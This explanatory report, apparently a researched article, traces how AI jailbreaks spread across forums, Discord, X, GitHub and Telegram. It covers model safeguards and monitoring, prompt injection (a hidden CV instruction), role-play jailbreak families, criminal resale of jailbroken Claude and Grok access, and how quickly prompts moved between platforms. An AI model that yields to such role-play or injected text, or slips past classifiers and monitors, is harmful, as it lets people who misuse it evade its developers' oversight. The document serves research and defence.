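# How Jailbreaks and Defences Spread Through Online Forums, Discord Servers and Social Media

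## What are these forums, and what other channels carry the same knowledge?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce output its developer meant to block. People have shared jailbreaks online since shortly after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Much of this sharing happens in places that weren't built for security research, including boards on Reddit, chat servers on Discord, accounts on X and code repositories on GitHub. Hobbyists mix there with red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, with or without the owner's invitation. Academic papers and developers' official notices contain some of the same knowledge but follow quite different rules.

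### How a chat model comes to refuse

The large language model behind a chatbot predicts text one small piece, or token, at a time. This process doesn't rule out dangerous answers, so developers add safeguards, meaning any measures that limit misuse of the model.

Training comes first, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare the model's answers, and further training shifts the model towards the ones they preferred, including refusals of dangerous requests. This gives the model a strong tendency to refuse such requests, but it can fail to do so when a request takes an unfamiliar form.

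Developers then place safety classifiers around the model. These are separate AI systems that check requests or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that read the model's internal activity as it writes and can stop an answer midway. In a 2026 post on its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said it sets its cybersecurity classifiers with a "safety margin", so they also block some harmless requests.

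A jailbreak that gets an answer may still bring the account to a reviewer's attention, because monitoring continues after the reply. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one current method at Anthropic. After each reply, the software adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude returns a verdict on whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, whether it refused, and a priority score for human review. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures don't account for conversations that both missed.

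To judge a claim that a model was jailbroken, readers need to know how many layers of defence were active, but a screenshot on a forum often doesn't show this. OpenAI runs jailbreak tests on the bare model, without the classifiers that surround it in the product, and notes that the result measures only one layer. An open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, comes without the developer's classifiers and monitoring. The only layer left is its training, which the user can also change.

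### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Suppose a film studio runs a chatbot that is meant to keep the ending of a new film secret. When a user asks for the ending directly, the chatbot politely refuses. The user then asks for a bedtime story told by a grandmother who saw the film last night, and the chatbot reveals the ending in the story. This is a role-play jailbreak. If the same framing worked for a wide range of blocked requests, it would be a universal jailbreak.

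In a prompt injection, someone places text in material an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve them for interview, and the model follows it.

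In a jailbreak, the user attacks the developer's rules, whereas a prompt injection usually comes from a third party and the user is the victim. The programmer Simon Willison, who introduced the term prompt injection in 2022, says that it requires an application that joins its developer's trusted instructions to somebody else's untrusted text, while jailbreaking is an attempt to subvert the safety filters of the model itself. Willison (2024) complained that people kept calling jailbreaking prompt injection, and they still do. OpenAI's 2026 system card, for example, has a category of "direct" prompt injection, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. The label on a forum post is thus weak evidence of which kind of attack the post describes.

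### The informal channels

The first communities formed within weeks of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared over the following year, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks using users' own tags and the researchers' checks. These are called in-the-wild prompts because researchers collect them from where users shared them instead of writing them for a study. A Discord server called Spreadsheet Warriors supplied jailbreaks dating back to December 2022. The earliest example of the most widely spread family of jailbreaks, a role-play prompt, appeared on a Reddit board for prompt-writing tips on 8 January 2023. By February, jailbreaks had a dedicated Reddit board, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which drew 12,800 members in six months, and a dedicated website called JailbreakChat.

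Reddit consists of user-run boards, or subreddits, where anyone with an account can start a thread or reply to one, and users' votes determine which posts are most visible. Volunteer moderators set each board's rules. Posters can tag their threads, and "Jailbreak" was one of the tags on r/ChatGPT when Shen and colleagues studied it. The board had 2.3 million accounts at the time. Hacker News, run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, works similarly but has no sub-boards. Its users mostly discuss links to material published elsewhere, so it spreads findings to programmers more than it originates them.

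Discord is a messaging service divided into servers, each with its own chat rooms, and a newcomer needs an invitation link to join one. These links are often easy to find. Shen and colleagues searched a public directory for "ChatGPT", looked at the 20 largest matching servers, and kept six that had rooms for collecting prompts. Other servers never appear in a directory. Telegram, another messaging service, offers both private groups and channels in which only the owner posts. Search engines index little of what people write on either service, and Shen and colleagues found posters who asked others to keep prompts off public sites to avoid detection.

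On X, an account posts without prior review, and its followers see the post and can share it. Explanations spread this way as well as boasts. On the teaching site Learn Prompting, one writer describes having confused jailbreaking with prompt injection until a public exchange on X. Riley Goodside had shown a new attack using invisible text, and the jailbreaker known as Pliny the Prompter asked whether it counted as prompt injection. Willison replied by explaining the distinction, and Kai Greshake drew a diagram of it.

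GitHub hosts code and Hugging Face hosts models and datasets. Both keep a dated history of every change, which makes them the best record among the informal channels. They also carry things that a forum post cannot, such as programs that automatically try thousands of prompts, collections of old jailbreaks for testing, and open-weight models altered so that they no longer refuse. Prompt-sharing sites are narrower. FlowGPT asks uploaders to name the model a prompt is for, and JailbreakChat let visitors vote on whether a prompt worked. JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023, which shows how fragile such a record is.

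LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are closer to academia. LessWrong is a public discussion site whose members have long been interested in AI risk, and the Alignment Forum is its companion for technical work on AI safety, where only approved members can post directly. Contributors publish article-length reports of experiments, and people who work in the field often comment on them.

### Papers, advisories and the comparison

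A research paper describes a method, tests it on named models and reports how often it worked. Many AI researchers post a preprint before any referee has read it, so "published" work may not have been checked. A vendor advisory is a developer's official notice of a flaw and its fix, often with a public catalogue number. It is typically short and lists the product, the affected versions, how serious the flaw is and what to install.

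| Channel | Who may post | Who checks a claim | Who can read it | What record remains | What rewards the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public boards (Reddit, Hacker News) | Anyone with an account, within the moderators' rules | Readers who try it and comment | Anyone | Dated threads, unless the author or a moderator deletes them | Votes, standing on the board |
| Invitation-only chat (Discord, private Telegram groups) | Members | Other members | Members | Chat logs that outsiders rarely see | Standing in the group, early access to others' finds |
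| Broadcast accounts (X) | Anyone with an account | Nobody beforehand; repliers afterwards | Nearly anyone | Dated posts, often screenshots; the author can delete them | Followers, attention, sometimes work |
| Repositories (GitHub, Hugging Face) | Anyone with an account | Anyone who runs the code or model | Anyone, unless the owner keeps it private | Full history of changes | Stars, downloads, a portfolio |
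| Prompt-sharing sites | Registered users | Voters and users of the prompt | Anyone, on most sites | Prompt pages, for as long as the site lasts | Votes, usage counts |
| Research forums (LessWrong, Alignment Forum) | Users whom moderators admit; approved members on the Alignment Forum | Commenters, many of them researchers | Anyone | Dated articles with their comments | Votes, reputation among researchers |
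| Research papers | Researchers, in practice | Referees; for a preprint, only its readers | Anyone, for a preprint | A fixed text that others cite | Citations, jobs |
| Vendor advisories | The developer | The developer's engineers, who reproduce the flaw | Anyone | A permanent notice, often with a number | Named credit, sometimes a payment |

The column on checking matters most. On the informal channels, readers check posts only after publication, if at all. Shen and colleagues noticed that comments under shared jailbreaks often focus on whether the prompt works. These comments provide a rough test, but commenters seldom record which model version they used or how many times they tried.

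### What software security had already built

People argued about where to publish software flaws long before chatbots existed. In the 1990s, people who found flaws often announced them on mailing lists, partly because companies ignored private letters, but attackers read the lists too. Coordinated disclosure developed as a compromise in which the finder reports the flaw privately, agrees with the company on a time for repair (90 days is common), and publishes when that time is up. When a flaw affects many companies, a neutral body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can pass the report to them.

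The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, which began in 1999, gives each publicly known flaw a number so that finders, vendors and customers can be sure they are referring to the same flaw. A companion scale, CVSS, rates severity from 0 to 10.

Bug bounties pay outsiders for reports of flaws within a stated scope, so a finder whose flaw falls outside it may get nothing. Some companies run a disclosure programme without payment, which still gives the finder some protection from being sued. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the policies of 264 AI companies and found that 40% ran a bounty, while 36% had no public channel for reports of any kind.

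### Why a jailbreak fits these arrangements badly

David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent that attack completely because databases separate commands from data, and the right code enforces the separation. A language model has no such separation and just predicts the most likely next token from all the text it is given, so David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed. Jailbreaks are hard to patch for a similar reason. Refusal is a tendency spread across the whole model, so no engineer can point to the line of code that let the grandmother's story through.

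A jailbreak also works only some of the time. Chatbots usually choose among likely tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can be refused on one attempt and answered on the next. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a jailbreak obtains the blocked output, as scored by a stated judge. Shen and colleagues put each question to the model five times with each prompt, and counted a success only when the reply answered the question. A more lenient judge would have given higher rates. Longpre and Appel's 2025 proposal, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, recommended that reports of bad outputs state how often those outputs appear. Ordinary bounty rules are written for flaws that the company can trigger at will, and Piao and colleagues quote Meta excluding AI problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced".

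Developers tend to block jailbreaks only partially. The clearest measurement comes from Shen and colleagues, who found that a November 2023 version of ChatGPT had cut the success rate of about 71% of the jailbreaks they tested to below 0.1. But when they changed a tenth of the words in the most effective remaining jailbreaks, the success rate rose from 0.477 to 0.857. That model is no longer in use and the figures don't apply to current ones, but the pattern explains why developers speak of mitigating a jailbreak rather than fixing it like a software bug. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that it reproduces reported jailbreaks, mitigates them and tests again, which is about as close as developers can get to the usual process for fixing bugs.

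A CVE entry normally names a product, but jailbreaks often carry over from one developer's model to another's. In 2023 the best prompts that Shen and colleagues had collected, most of them written for ChatGPT, succeeded at rates above 0.9 on four other companies' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies do not by default share the reports they receive, so the finder has to notify each company separately. The paper prefers the word "flaw" to "vulnerability" and defines it broadly, as conditions that allow someone to violate a policy on the safety or security of the system, which plainly covers jailbreaks.

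Many companies' bounty rules take a narrower view. Among the policies Piao and colleagues examined, 11 mentioned jailbreaking and only three of those accepted it, compared with 10 of 14 for prompt injection and nine of nine for unauthorised access to data. The counts are small, but the ordering makes sense because a company can identify the victim of a stolen database, while a jailbreak, in Google's words, "impacts a user's own session", and any harm comes later and somewhere else. Some security researchers argue that only the outcome matters. On that view, a prompt injection that leaks customer records is an ordinary vulnerability and can go through the ordinary channels, but there is less reason to treat a jailbreak that only produces text the same way.

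How harmful that text is depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, which is usually called capability gain or uplift. CVSS was not built to measure this, and Anthropic wrote in 2026 that there was no agreed framework for describing a jailbreak's severity. Without a number, a rating or a patch date, a jailbreak may never enter the official record, and the thread where somebody first posted it can be the only dated evidence of it.

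## Who takes part, and what do they want?

Most forum posters use pseudonyms, so a thread reveals little about who wrote it or why. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) gives the fullest account of the people behind the early jailbreaks. In December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, the researchers interviewed 28 people who were openly attacking language models and showing others the results. PLOS One published the study in 2025.

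### The early enthusiasts

The researchers first approached the people who took part most in online discussions and demonstrations of jailbreaking, then asked each of them to suggest others. They stopped after 28 interviews because the later ones added little. The group included professors, software engineers, a game designer, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Eight had doctorates, while others had finished only high school, dropped out of community college or taught themselves. Twenty-four were men. The researchers approached twelve people who weren't men, and only four agreed to talk. The researchers thank Willison, Goodside and Greshake in their acknowledgements, and all three took part in the exchange on X about invisible text, so the circle of people involved was probably small.

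Inie and colleagues used grounded theory, a method from sociology in which researchers build an explanation from what people tell them instead of testing a hypothesis. They attached 265 labels to more than 2,000 passages in about 27 hours of recordings, grouped the labels into 16 categories, and worked out how the categories relate, for example what drives people to attack a model and what they do as a result. They also asked interviewees to share their screens and attack a model live, since people often can't describe a skill they have learned by practice. One interviewee helped with the analysis, and the acknowledgements list Stray, the second author, among the participants. Their involvement gave the researchers an insider's understanding, but it also means the study is partly the community's description of itself.

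The researchers deliberately give few counts, using "most" for more than 14 of the 28 participants and "many" for seven to 13. Most participants attacked models for fun, in their own time. One would wonder whether a model would do a particular thing, then spend an hour or two trying variations. Many also worried about what would happen if nobody tested the models in public. One wanted people to see that developers' control over their models fails against a clever opponent, and another wanted to warn programmers against building applications that prompt injection could break.

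Recognition was another motive. Many participants mentioned the credit they got for contributing to the discussion, and one had written a post that about 100,000 people saw. A former improviser treated the cycle of attacking, publishing and answering replies as a performance. Some had professional reasons: they already worked on a company's red team or hoped to, and one said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this."

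None of the 28 interviewees expressed any wish to do harm, and Inie and colleagues then made the absence of malice part of their definition of red-teaming. This is weak evidence about jailbreakers in general, because the researchers recruited people who published openly and, as they acknowledge, nobody was likely to confess a crime to them. Such interviews can show in far more detail than a questionnaire what motivates people who are willing to talk, but they can't show how common malicious users were.

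The participants worried most often about misinformation, automated hacking and attacks on systems that act on the text they read. Several doubted that offensive language deserved the attention it got. One argued that a rude answer is no big deal if only the person who provoked it sees it. Google's bounty rules are based on much the same reasoning.

### Trial, error and group chats

Hobbyists typically spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on one attack, or up to a day if they meant to write about it. Few began with a plan. They tried a request, read the answer, changed the request and tried again, relying on intuition from earlier attempts. One participant compared this to hacking at something with a machete. Another preferred "pile of powders and potions" to "toolbox", because people know what a tool does. Methods stopped working from week to week as developers updated their models.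 The general strategies lasted longer than particular techniques, so it helped more to understand why a prompt had worked than to copy it.

The participants learned mostly from each other. One estimated that the active core was at most a dozen people on Twitter (now X), who met in group chats and built on one another's ideas as improvisers do. The wider community was spread over Twitter, Reddit, Discord and the workplace chat service Slack, where professional red-teamers from different companies had an invitation-only group. Someone mentioned learning about prompt injections from TikTok.

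Professionals also depended on these places. A member of one red team said it had started from an academic framework for attacking AI systems. When the team turned to models that produce text, it started over and did what Twitter users had been doing for months. In this case at least, the hobbyists' approach reached professionals before a formal method did.

Most participants had no system for storing prompts or results, though many thought they should have one. One had notes scattered across a phone app and GitHub threads. Much of the community's knowledge existed only in screenshots, so people who collected and annotated examples on a blog were unusually useful. The author of one such collection stressed to the interviewers that other people had come up with most of the examples in it.

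### A shared vocabulary

At the time, the activity had no agreed name. Six participants called it prompt engineering, four called it red-teaming, four called it prompt injection, and only two called it jailbreaking. At least 18 other terms came up, including alchemy and spellcasting. Inie and colleagues tried to bring some order by cataloguing 12 strategies and 35 techniques. They mostly kept the participants' names for the techniques but named the strategies themselves.

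| Category | Strategies | General idea | Techniques listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Code and encoding, prompt injection, stylising | Change the form of the text, for example its tone or notation | 15 |
| Rhetoric | Persuasion and manipulation, Socratic questioning | Use arguments of the kind that work on people | 5 |
| Possible worlds | Emulations, world building | Describe a setting in which different rules apply | 3 |
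| Fictionalising | Switching genres, re-storying, role-play | Put the request inside a familiar genre, story or character | 7 |
| Stratagems | Scattershot, meta-prompting | Exploit the model's randomness, or ask the model itself for ideas | 5 |

The catalogue lets people recognise that two prompts with no words in common belong to the same family. Its categories are rather loose, though. One technique appears under two strategies, so there are only 34 distinct techniques. The researchers class the story told by a dead grandmother as distraction, a kind of persuasion, although most people would probably call it role-play. They also list prompt injection as one strategy among others, the same mixing of terms that Willison complained about. Inie and colleagues found that later academic classifications largely overlap with theirs, but they warn that many of the techniques had stopped working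 on the most popular models by publication. The catalogue therefore records how people thought about attacks in early 2023 and is not a guide to current weaknesses.

### Ordinary users

Someone who has never visited a jailbreaking board may still try to get round a refusal. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed adults in the United Kingdom in June and July 2024 to find out how many people try this. They screened 3,270 people through Prolific, a company that recruits paid survey participants. The sample closely matched the population by age, gender and ethnicity, and 1,166 people (35.7%) used a chatbot at least once a week. The researchers invited these weekly users to a longer survey and kept 906 of them after removing careless and rushed answers.

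The researchers asked about jailbreaking in two steps, so that people didn't need to know the word. They first asked whether a chatbot had ever refused a task, and 351 people remembered at least one refusal. They then asked those people whether they had ever tried to make it produce what it had refused, and 231 said they had. This is about two-thirds of those who remembered a refusal, and 25.5% of all 906 weekly users. The paper also gives a figure of 28%, which is the share of the 834 people whose answers to the first question it reports.

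Neither figure is a share of all adults. If the 906 are typical of weekly users, about 9% of UK adults were weekly users who had tried this by mid-2024. Adults who used chatbots less often would add some more, but Grosse and Ebert did not question them.

People could give more than one motive, so the shares in the table overlap.

| Answer | People | Share of the 906 weekly users | Share of the 231 who had tried |
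|---|---|---|---|
| Had tried to get round a refusal | 231 | 25.5% | 100% |
| To explore the chatbot's capabilities and limits | 129 | 14.2% | 56% |
| For entertainment | 121 | 13.4% | 52% |
| To get specific information | 120 | 13.2% | 52% |

The three motives were about equally common, and 103 people named at least two of them. The paper's figure of 191 people with a single motive can't be right, because its other counts allow only about 126.

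Half of those who tried therefore wanted the answer itself, at least in part, whereas Inie's participants mostly talked about play, curiosity and concern. But wanting an answer isn't necessarily sinister. One respondent was writing a book with a chatbot that wouldn't describe a gory scene. Another knew that the chatbot had misread a harmless request. Grosse and Ebert count any attempt to overcome a refusal as jailbreaking, which is much broader than what forum posters usually mean. They suggest that "exploring a new technology" might describe most cases better. Their four questions on the subject covered refusals, attempts and motives, but not whether the attempts worked or where people had learned to make them, so the survey doesn't show how many of the 231 had ever used a prompt from a forum.

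Men were about twice as likely as women to have tried jailbreaking (168 of 520 men, or 32%, against 60 of 380 women, or 16%), a statistically significant difference. People who rated their own knowledge of chatbots more highly also tried more often. Younger people tried slightly more often than older ones, but that difference was not significant once the researchers had corrected for the number of tests they ran. Motives did not differ significantly by age, gender or self-rated knowledge. When Grosse and Ebert combined the characteristics in one statistical model, it could not predict who would try. They point out that some of the characteristics are correlated, such as knowledge of chatbots and of technology generally, and that this may have hidden real effects.

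Inie and colleagues cite a 92-person study by Yu and colleagues in which people without specialist training managed to jailbreak models, though those who thought they knew more about jailbreaking tended to succeed more often.

The survey's figures depend on what people remembered and were willing to admit. Anonymity makes people more willing to admit things, and chat logs can reduce the reliance on memory. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) analysed over 2 million real conversations from jailbreaking communities and general-purpose chatbots. By their measures, which included the variety of words people used, jailbreak attempts were not significantly more complex than ordinary conversations. This is consistent with jailbreaking needing little special skill, though the logs don't record why people typed their requests.

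Some motives fall outside the survey's three categories. On social media, people sometimes try to jailbreak accounts they suspect are political bots. Day, Jezierska and Woodgate (2026) defend this in *Ignore All Previous Instructions* as a non-violent way for users to resist manipulation without waiting for the platform to act.

### People who sell access

Other people want money. Open Measures, a company that tracks threats across online platforms, studied where jailbreakers gather. Its researcher Ryan Aliapoulios told IT Brew, in *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, that a niche interest had become an ecosystem that used different platforms for different purposes. People discover methods on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and develop them together on Discord. Sellers then offer their products on Telegram. People also use X for promotion, often linking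 to Discord servers, although Aliapoulios called this last point more a subjective interpretation than a finding from data.

The scheme is plausible, since Discord's chat rooms suit joint work and Telegram's channels suit advertising, but it is probably too simple. Stevens's *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* reports that in research covering July 2025 to July 2026, the security company Bitsight found jailbreak activity on forums, GitHub and Telegram, in direct messages and in marketplace-style conversations. The division Aliapoulios described leaves out GitHub. Also, not everyone who looks for methods on 4chan becomes a seller. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* describes users learning to make sexual images in private as the legal consequences of sharing them grew.

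Three cases from the summer of 2026 show what sellers offer. Kriminal is a subscription chatbot whose operators market it directly to cybercriminals. Todd reported in August, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, that anyone can find it through Google and that it has a public page with five price levels and a cryptocurrency checkout. The security company ThreatDown concluded that Kriminal resells jailbroken access to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Such a service saves customers the trial and error that Inie's participants enjoyed, and the seller has to find another jailbreak when one stops working.

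In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* that a Russian-speaking actor known as Trim had built a commercial penetration-testing tool on jailbroken Claude models. Penetration testing means probing a computer system for ways in. Companies pay for it to find their own weaknesses, but criminals can use the same tool on other people's systems. Trim doesn't seem to have kept the method exclusive for long. Three days later, Antipov (2026) reported in *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник*, on the Russian site SecurityLab, that cybercriminals had begun testing and spreading a way round Claude's restrictions.

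The security company Sophos found a seller on a hacking forum offering subscriptions to Luciferus, an uncensored AI service. According to *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026), Luciferus can generate malware. Its selling point is that customers don't need to jailbreak ChatGPT or Claude. It is evidence of demand for AI without refusals, but not by itself of trade in jailbroken access.

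Most of these findings come from companies that sell protection or monitoring, which gain when potential customers are alarmed. For example, Open Measures' *In 2026, New Threats Are Emerging on 6 Platforms* advises security teams to watch six platforms and adds that all six are available through the company's own product. The same article reports a fourfold rise between 2025 and 2026 in keyword matches in Telegram channels where brokers deal in stolen accounts. More customers would raise that count, but so would more advertising or automated posting.

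Vendors' commercial interest is a reason to read their numbers carefully, but it doesn't make their findings false, and some vendors admit how weak their evidence is. Stevens writes that early jailbreak sharing was "largely noisy, unverified, and often didn't work". The security company ZeroFox warns in *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) that it cannot always verify its information independently. It found people discussing what it calls "alleged" jailbreaks of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, models that Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. It also found jailbreaks for older Claude models on offer on a Telegram channel. Jailbreaks offered for sale may not work, and a criminal who buys a useless one is unlikely to report the seller to the police.

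### How much of the talk is crime?

Even on a forum devoted to cybercrime, many people aren't discussing crimes. In *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum*, Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues (2026) studied a leaked database from nulled.io, with about 3.5 million posts from January 2015 to May 2016. They used a language model to classify the opening post of each thread as crime-related, benign or grey. Grey posts might help a criminal but did not clearly break the law. The model agreed with human labels on 83 of 100 test posts.

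About a quarter of the opening posts were openly about crime, and about 41% were grey. More than a third of the users who started threads disclosed criminal activity at least once. The rest wrote only benign or grey opening posts, on subjects that included films and photo editing. Counting every member of such a forum as a criminal would therefore exaggerate the problem considerably.

Researchers can also make the opposite error, because collecting public posts shows them only the people who post. Nearly 600,000 accounts joined nulled.io in those 17 months, but only about 300,000 users wrote a public post or comment that the researchers could analyse, and only about 33,000 started a thread. The leak also contained several hundred thousand private messages, which researchers collecting only public pages would have missed. Some members may have committed crimes without mentioning them anywhere.

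These posts are older than ChatGPT, so they can't show how much criminals use AI, but they do show why counting posts about jailbreaks is a poor way to measure it. AI developers can measure this better because they can see what an account did. OpenAI says in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that malicious users typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages of an operation. A jailbreak would therefore be at most one part of their work.

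Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Financially motivated criminals, suspected state-sponsored groups and others ran them using Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None involved the Fable or Mythos models whose alleged jailbreaks ZeroFox had seen people discussing in June, except for one case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers. This gap between talk and known use is notable, but it's weaker evidence than it looks because Anthropic chose the most novel and notable cases, not typical ones, and could describe only misuse it had detected. The two new models had also been out for less than three months.

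## How do jailbreaks spread from one platform to another, and how fast?

The most detailed measurements of how jailbreaks move between platforms are now three years old. They come from a study that Shen and colleagues released in 2023 and published in 2024, with data ending in December 2023. Researchers still rely on it. For example, *JailMeter* (2026), a framework for evaluating jailbreak attacks, cites the study's collection and includes similar hand-written role-play prompts. The models Shen and colleagues tested are long out of date, so the results are a historical baseline.

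### How Shen and colleagues built their collection

The prompts came from 14 sources. The researchers ranked Reddit boards by how many posts mentioned ChatGPT and chose three where people shared prompts. They took the posts from Pushshift and Arctic Shift, two public Reddit archives, and wrote a program to pick out prompts in each board's usual format. They relied on users' tags to find jailbreaks on r/ChatGPT and r/ChatGPTPromptGenius, and treated every prompt on r/ChatGPTJailbreak as a likely jailbreak. Two of the researchers then checked what the program had found.

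The researchers collected every post in the prompt-sharing channels of six Discord servers. They also used three websites (FlowGPT, JailbreakChat and AIPRM) and two existing datasets. AIPRM is a browser extension with about a million users that offers ready-made prompts.

| Type of source | Sources | Prompts | Jailbreaks | Latest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit boards | 3 | 1,055 | 425 | November 2023 |
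| Discord servers | 6 | 1,106 | 469 | December 2023 |
| Websites | 3 | 12,763 | 509 | December 2023 (FlowGPT only) |
| Existing datasets | 2 | 216 | 2 | No dates |
| Total | 14 | 15,140 | 1,405 | |

The totals are sums of the counts for each source, so a text found in two places apparently counts twice. This double counting suits a study of spread, but it means there were probably fewer than 1,405 distinct jailbreaks.

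Most of the labels came from users' tags. To check the labels, three people independently labelled a random sample of 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts, and they agreed almost perfectly. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter test in *JailbreaksOverTime*, keeping only universal jailbreaks. They started with 3,219 prompts labelled as jailbreaks in the dataset, more than in the original paper, and they don't explain the difference. Removing duplicates left 2,674, of which only about 900 were universal. Over a thousand of the rest were role-play prompts for a single purpose, often long stories meant to draw explicit content from weakly protected models, and all of them came from FlowGPT.

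### Families of prompts and the people who posted them

To follow a jailbreak across platforms, Shen and colleagues had to decide which prompts were versions of the same one. They compared every pair by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, and converted this into a similarity score. They linked pairs that scored above 0.5, and a clustering algorithm found 131 clusters in the resulting network. The paper calls these clusters communities, but "families" is a clearer name because they group texts, not people.

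This method is good at catching prompts that people copied with small changes. It would usually miss a translation, or a rewrite that kept the idea but changed the words, and count it as new, so ideas probably spread further than the families show.

About 91% of the families contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families appeared in two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 larger families averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people share and adapt jailbreaks that work, while the rest soon disappear. That is plausible, but this comparison can't establish it, because a family of three prompts can't appear in seven sources however well the prompts work.

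Of the 7,308 accounts that shared any kind of prompt, 803 shared at least one jailbreak, and 632 of those (79%) did so only once. But 28 accounts kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each, or about 250 prompts in total (18% of the collection). The most prolific was a Discord account that shared 36 jailbreaks on three servers over 250 days and quickly adapted its prompts from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Inie's interviewees described a similar pattern, with a small active core and many occasional participants.

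It is harder to tell who carried prompts from one place to another. The account totals for the separate sources add up to 838, only 35 more than the overall total, so the researchers could match few accounts across sources. But people often use different names on different sites, so in most cases the data can't show whether an author reposted their own jailbreak or a reader copied it.

### How long the moves took

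Jailbreaks generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. The most widespread family, a set of role-play prompts, began on one Reddit board on 8 January 2023 and reached other boards and Discord on 9 February. The last copy in the collection dates from 11 October. The researchers suggest that the family died out because OpenAI and other developers kept patching their models against it.

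A family called "Anarchy" spread much more slowly. It started on Discord on 3 April 2023 and took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The last recorded copy appeared on 9 September. The requests to keep prompts off public sites came from Discord comments about this family, and the researchers concluded that the delay may have been intentional.

The comments are good evidence that some members wanted secrecy, but weaker evidence that secrecy caused the delay, since a jailbreak can also stay in one place because few outsiders want it. If members of invitation-only servers commonly keep jailbreaks to themselves for months, public boards would be a poor place to look for new ones, but one family of jailbreaks is too little evidence to tell how common this was.

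The delays behind the 23-day average also vary a lot. Shen and colleagues don't state how many families the average covers. If it covers the large families they charted, it includes at most nine, because two of the 11 appeared only on FlowGPT. If it also includes the 109 days for "Anarchy", the others must have averaged about 12 days or less. A typical popular jailbreak may therefore have reached the websites within two weeks.

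The main source of jailbreaks seemed to shift from Reddit and Discord to websites in September 2023. Until August, Reddit and Discord had supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks, but in the following months more than 75% came from websites. Shen and colleagues thought people had begun to package prompts with models and offer them on websites as a kind of service, while promoting them in the older communities.

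This change may have been smaller than it appears. The collection has no AIPRM prompts after June 2023 and no JailbreakChat prompts after May, so "websites" in the autumn means only FlowGPT. All the role-play prompts that Piet and colleagues removed in their first round of filtering also came from FlowGPT. The two families seen only on FlowGPT began in May and August 2023, and their most distinctive words include "rpg", "char" and "explicit", which suggests that they are role-play prompts too. The rise may therefore partly reflect people on one site tagging sexual role-play as jailbreaks, rather than users moving there from Reddit and Discord.

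### What a lag measures

A lag in this study is the time between the earliest copy the researchers found on one platform and the earliest copy they found on another. Missing copies distort it in a predictable way. Suppose a jailbreak really appears on Discord on day *a* and on Reddit on day *b*. The researchers first find it *x* days late on Discord and *y* days late on Reddit. The measured lag is then

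(*b* − *a*) + (*y* − *x*).

If researchers find a jailbreak equally late on both platforms, the errors cancel out. If they find it later on Discord, the measured lag from Discord to Reddit is too short, and the order can even appear reversed. For example, someone posts a jailbreak on a private Discord server on 1 March, and another person copies it to Reddit on 11 March. The researchers can't see the private server and first find the prompt on a public one on 20 March. Their data would show it moving from Reddit to Discord in nine days, when it had moved from Discord to Reddit in ten.

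Shen and colleagues certainly missed some copies. They covered only six Discord servers, all found through a public directory. Their program recognized prompts only in the usual format, and it found 225 in the 1,602 posts on r/ChatGPTJailbreak. Many of the other posts were surely questions and comments, but some probably contained jailbreaks in screenshots or in text that didn't follow that format. On r/ChatGPT, they would have missed any jailbreak posted without the right tag.

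These gaps affect the two main results differently. If earlier copies were hidden on private servers, the true delay before a jailbreak reached the websites was longer than 23 days. An untagged copy of "Anarchy" on Reddit would make the true delay shorter than 142 days. Any family that hadn't reached a second platform by the end of 2023 has no measured lag, so the average leaves out the slowest cases.

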